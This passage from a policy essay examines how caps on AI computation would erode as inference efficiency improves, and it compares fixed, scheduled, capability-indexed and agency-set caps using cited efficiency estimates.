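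Price is also an unreliable guide to computation when comparing models from different companies. Gemini 4 Argon processed about 5.6 times as many uncached tokens per attempt as Opus 5.5, counting both input and output, but its attempts cost only 1.6 times as much. A regulator who judged computation by price would greatly underestimate Argon's computation relative to Opus 5.5's, unless Argon uses much less computation per token. Neither company publishes its models' computation per token.

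Chips' inference performance is also improving faster than their rated computing speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap on peak throughput would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work after a year, even with no improvement in the models. A cap on achieved throughput would remove much of this gain, because chips that spend less time waiting perform more operations that count toward the cap.

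### What the cap allows after three years

If a job takes g times fewer operations each year, a fixed cap supports g^n times as much work after n years. To hold the work constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by the same number. The table applies this to the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s for the three most discussed rates:

| Gain per year | Work under a fixed cap after three years | Cap that would hold the work constant | That cap in H100s |
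|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 3,700 |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 460 |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 24 |

If the cap supports 6 million workers today, as the estimate from OpenAI's fleet implies, after three years it would support 160 million at the lowest of these rates, 1.3 billion at the middle one, and 25 billion at the highest, which is about three times the human population. A cap low enough to prevent this would be close to the 10^16 FLOP/s in Aguirre's earlier proposal.

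The table probably overstates the gains, because it applies training estimates to inference. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a model's size, and therefore its computation per token, grows with the square root of its training computation. If better methods cut the training computation needed for the same ability to a sixteenth each year, the model would shrink to about a quarter of its size each year, and inference would become 4 times as efficient instead of 16. By this rule, the fixed cap would support 5, 15 or 64 times as much work after three years.

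The more direct evidence also points to slower gains in inference. The energy measurements suggest about 1.8 times a year, while the estimate from open models' prices and the comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 both suggest about 3. An unchanged cap would then support 6 to 27 times as much work after three years. The larger estimates matter more for Aguirre's cap on total computation. If efficiency improved 16 times a year, then three years from now a developer could use about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, to train a model as capable as one that now takes 10^27 FLOP.

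### Lowering the cap on a schedule

A government could write the reduction into law, for example by dividing the rate cap by 3 every year. Companies could plan for the cuts, and each one wouldn't require a new political fight. But the law would have to assume a rate of efficiency improvement, and researchers disagree about that rate. If inference became 1.8 times as efficient each year, the permitted work would fall to about a fifth in three years. If it became 6 times as efficient each year, the permitted work would double every year.

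Operators who rely on older software would lose the most capacity. A company whose models became 3 times as efficient each year could keep running the same number of agents, but one whose models didn't improve could run only a third as many after a year. If regulators used the compute causal graph, the cap would restrict companies that run large teams of cooperating agents, not ordinary chat services.

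Lowering a rate cap does not make any existing model illegal, because the operator can run fewer copies, but lowering a total cap can. Suppose a developer legally trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP and regulators then lower the total cap to 3 × 10^26. Every new output would break the law, because the training counts toward the total and can't be undone. Regulators would have to exempt older models, which would give their owners a lasting advantage over newcomers, or force companies to withdraw products that people depend on. If the developer had published the weights, regulators could not withdraw the model. Keep the Future Human warns that deployed systems are extremely difficult to roll back once their capabilities spread, which is an argument for starting with a low total cap.

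A lower cap also brings smaller operators under the rules. A system of 3,700 H100s costs around $115 million at today's prices, and many more companies can afford that than can afford a $3 billion system. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that monitoring of training has to expand over time or begin with a large share of the world's computing power.

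### Tying the cap to measured capability

Regulators could measure efficiency gains instead of guessing their rate in advance. Every year they could test how much computation the best available models need for a fixed set of jobs, and reset the cap to support the same number of workers. This requires a scale that measures how much better one model is than another, not just which is better.

Zhu's price index shows how unreliable such a scale can be. It rests on 4,605 benchmark scores, with ten older benchmarks linking earlier and later models. Six of the ten showed signs that newer models may have trained on the questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the models' ranking, but in some versions of the index it cut the estimated rate of price decline by more than half. The estimates ranged from 29% to 59% a year across Zhu's six versions. If regulators used a similar index for computation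 over three years, they would lower the cap by a factor of between 3 and 14, depending on technical choices that few legislators would understand.

The cap would also move in jumps. Half of the decline in Zhu's index happened in two months, February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. An operator could lose a large part of its allowance because a competitor released a new model. Companies would have a reason to hide their efficiency gains or keep their best models internal, where the regulator's tests would miss them.

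A variation would give each model its own cap, equal to the permitted number of workers multiplied by the computation rate one worker needs with that model. A more efficient model would get a lower cap, and older models would keep theirs. But better instructions and tools can make a model more capable after its release, so regulators would have to keep testing old models. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. That would limit how quickly each worker becomes more capable, which a cap on the number of workers does not do, but it would rely on the same kind of measurement.

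### Leaving the number to an agency

Aguirre's plan takes this route. An agency can weigh evidence that no formula captures, and it can make exceptions, such as for an older model that hospitals depend on. But this flexibility would leave companies building data centers without knowing next year's cap.

The cap would loosen whenever the agency failed to agree on a change, so delay would harm the public. Keep the Future Human notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. A cap left unchanged for that long would allow 47 times as much work if efficiency tripled each year, and 530 times as much if it rose sixfold each year. An agency should be quicker than a legislature, but companies would have every reason to argue that the evidence was still uncertain, and they would usually be right.

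A better arrangement would probably combine an agency with a schedule, so that the cap falls every year unless the agency votes to hold it. Operators who wanted more computation would then have to justify it. The agency would still have to choose how fast the cap falls at first, and the best-supported estimate is that inference efficiency improves 2 to 3 times a year.

### How low the cap could go

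All of these methods push the cap toward the speed of hardware that ordinary people own. If regulators lowered the cap to keep the permitted work constant, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would fall to the level of the single consumer graphics card in Aguirre's 2023 footnote in about 11 years if efficiency grew 3-fold a year, 7 years if it grew 6-fold and less than 5 if it grew 16-fold. Under the square-root rule, it would take twice as long. Consumer cards are also getting faster, which shortens the time. Below that level, governments would have to control home computers or accept that anyone could run what the original cap was meant to prohibit.

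Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms may in time require an even lower limit, or that the amount of computation may become "largely irrelevant". Governments would then need rules based on a system's risks or capabilities. In a footnote, he cites a finding that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a computation limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved as fast. The same rate appears in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, and nearly all estimates for training language models are higher. Aguirre still thinks the caps are worth having, because they would give people more time and more control over what happens next.
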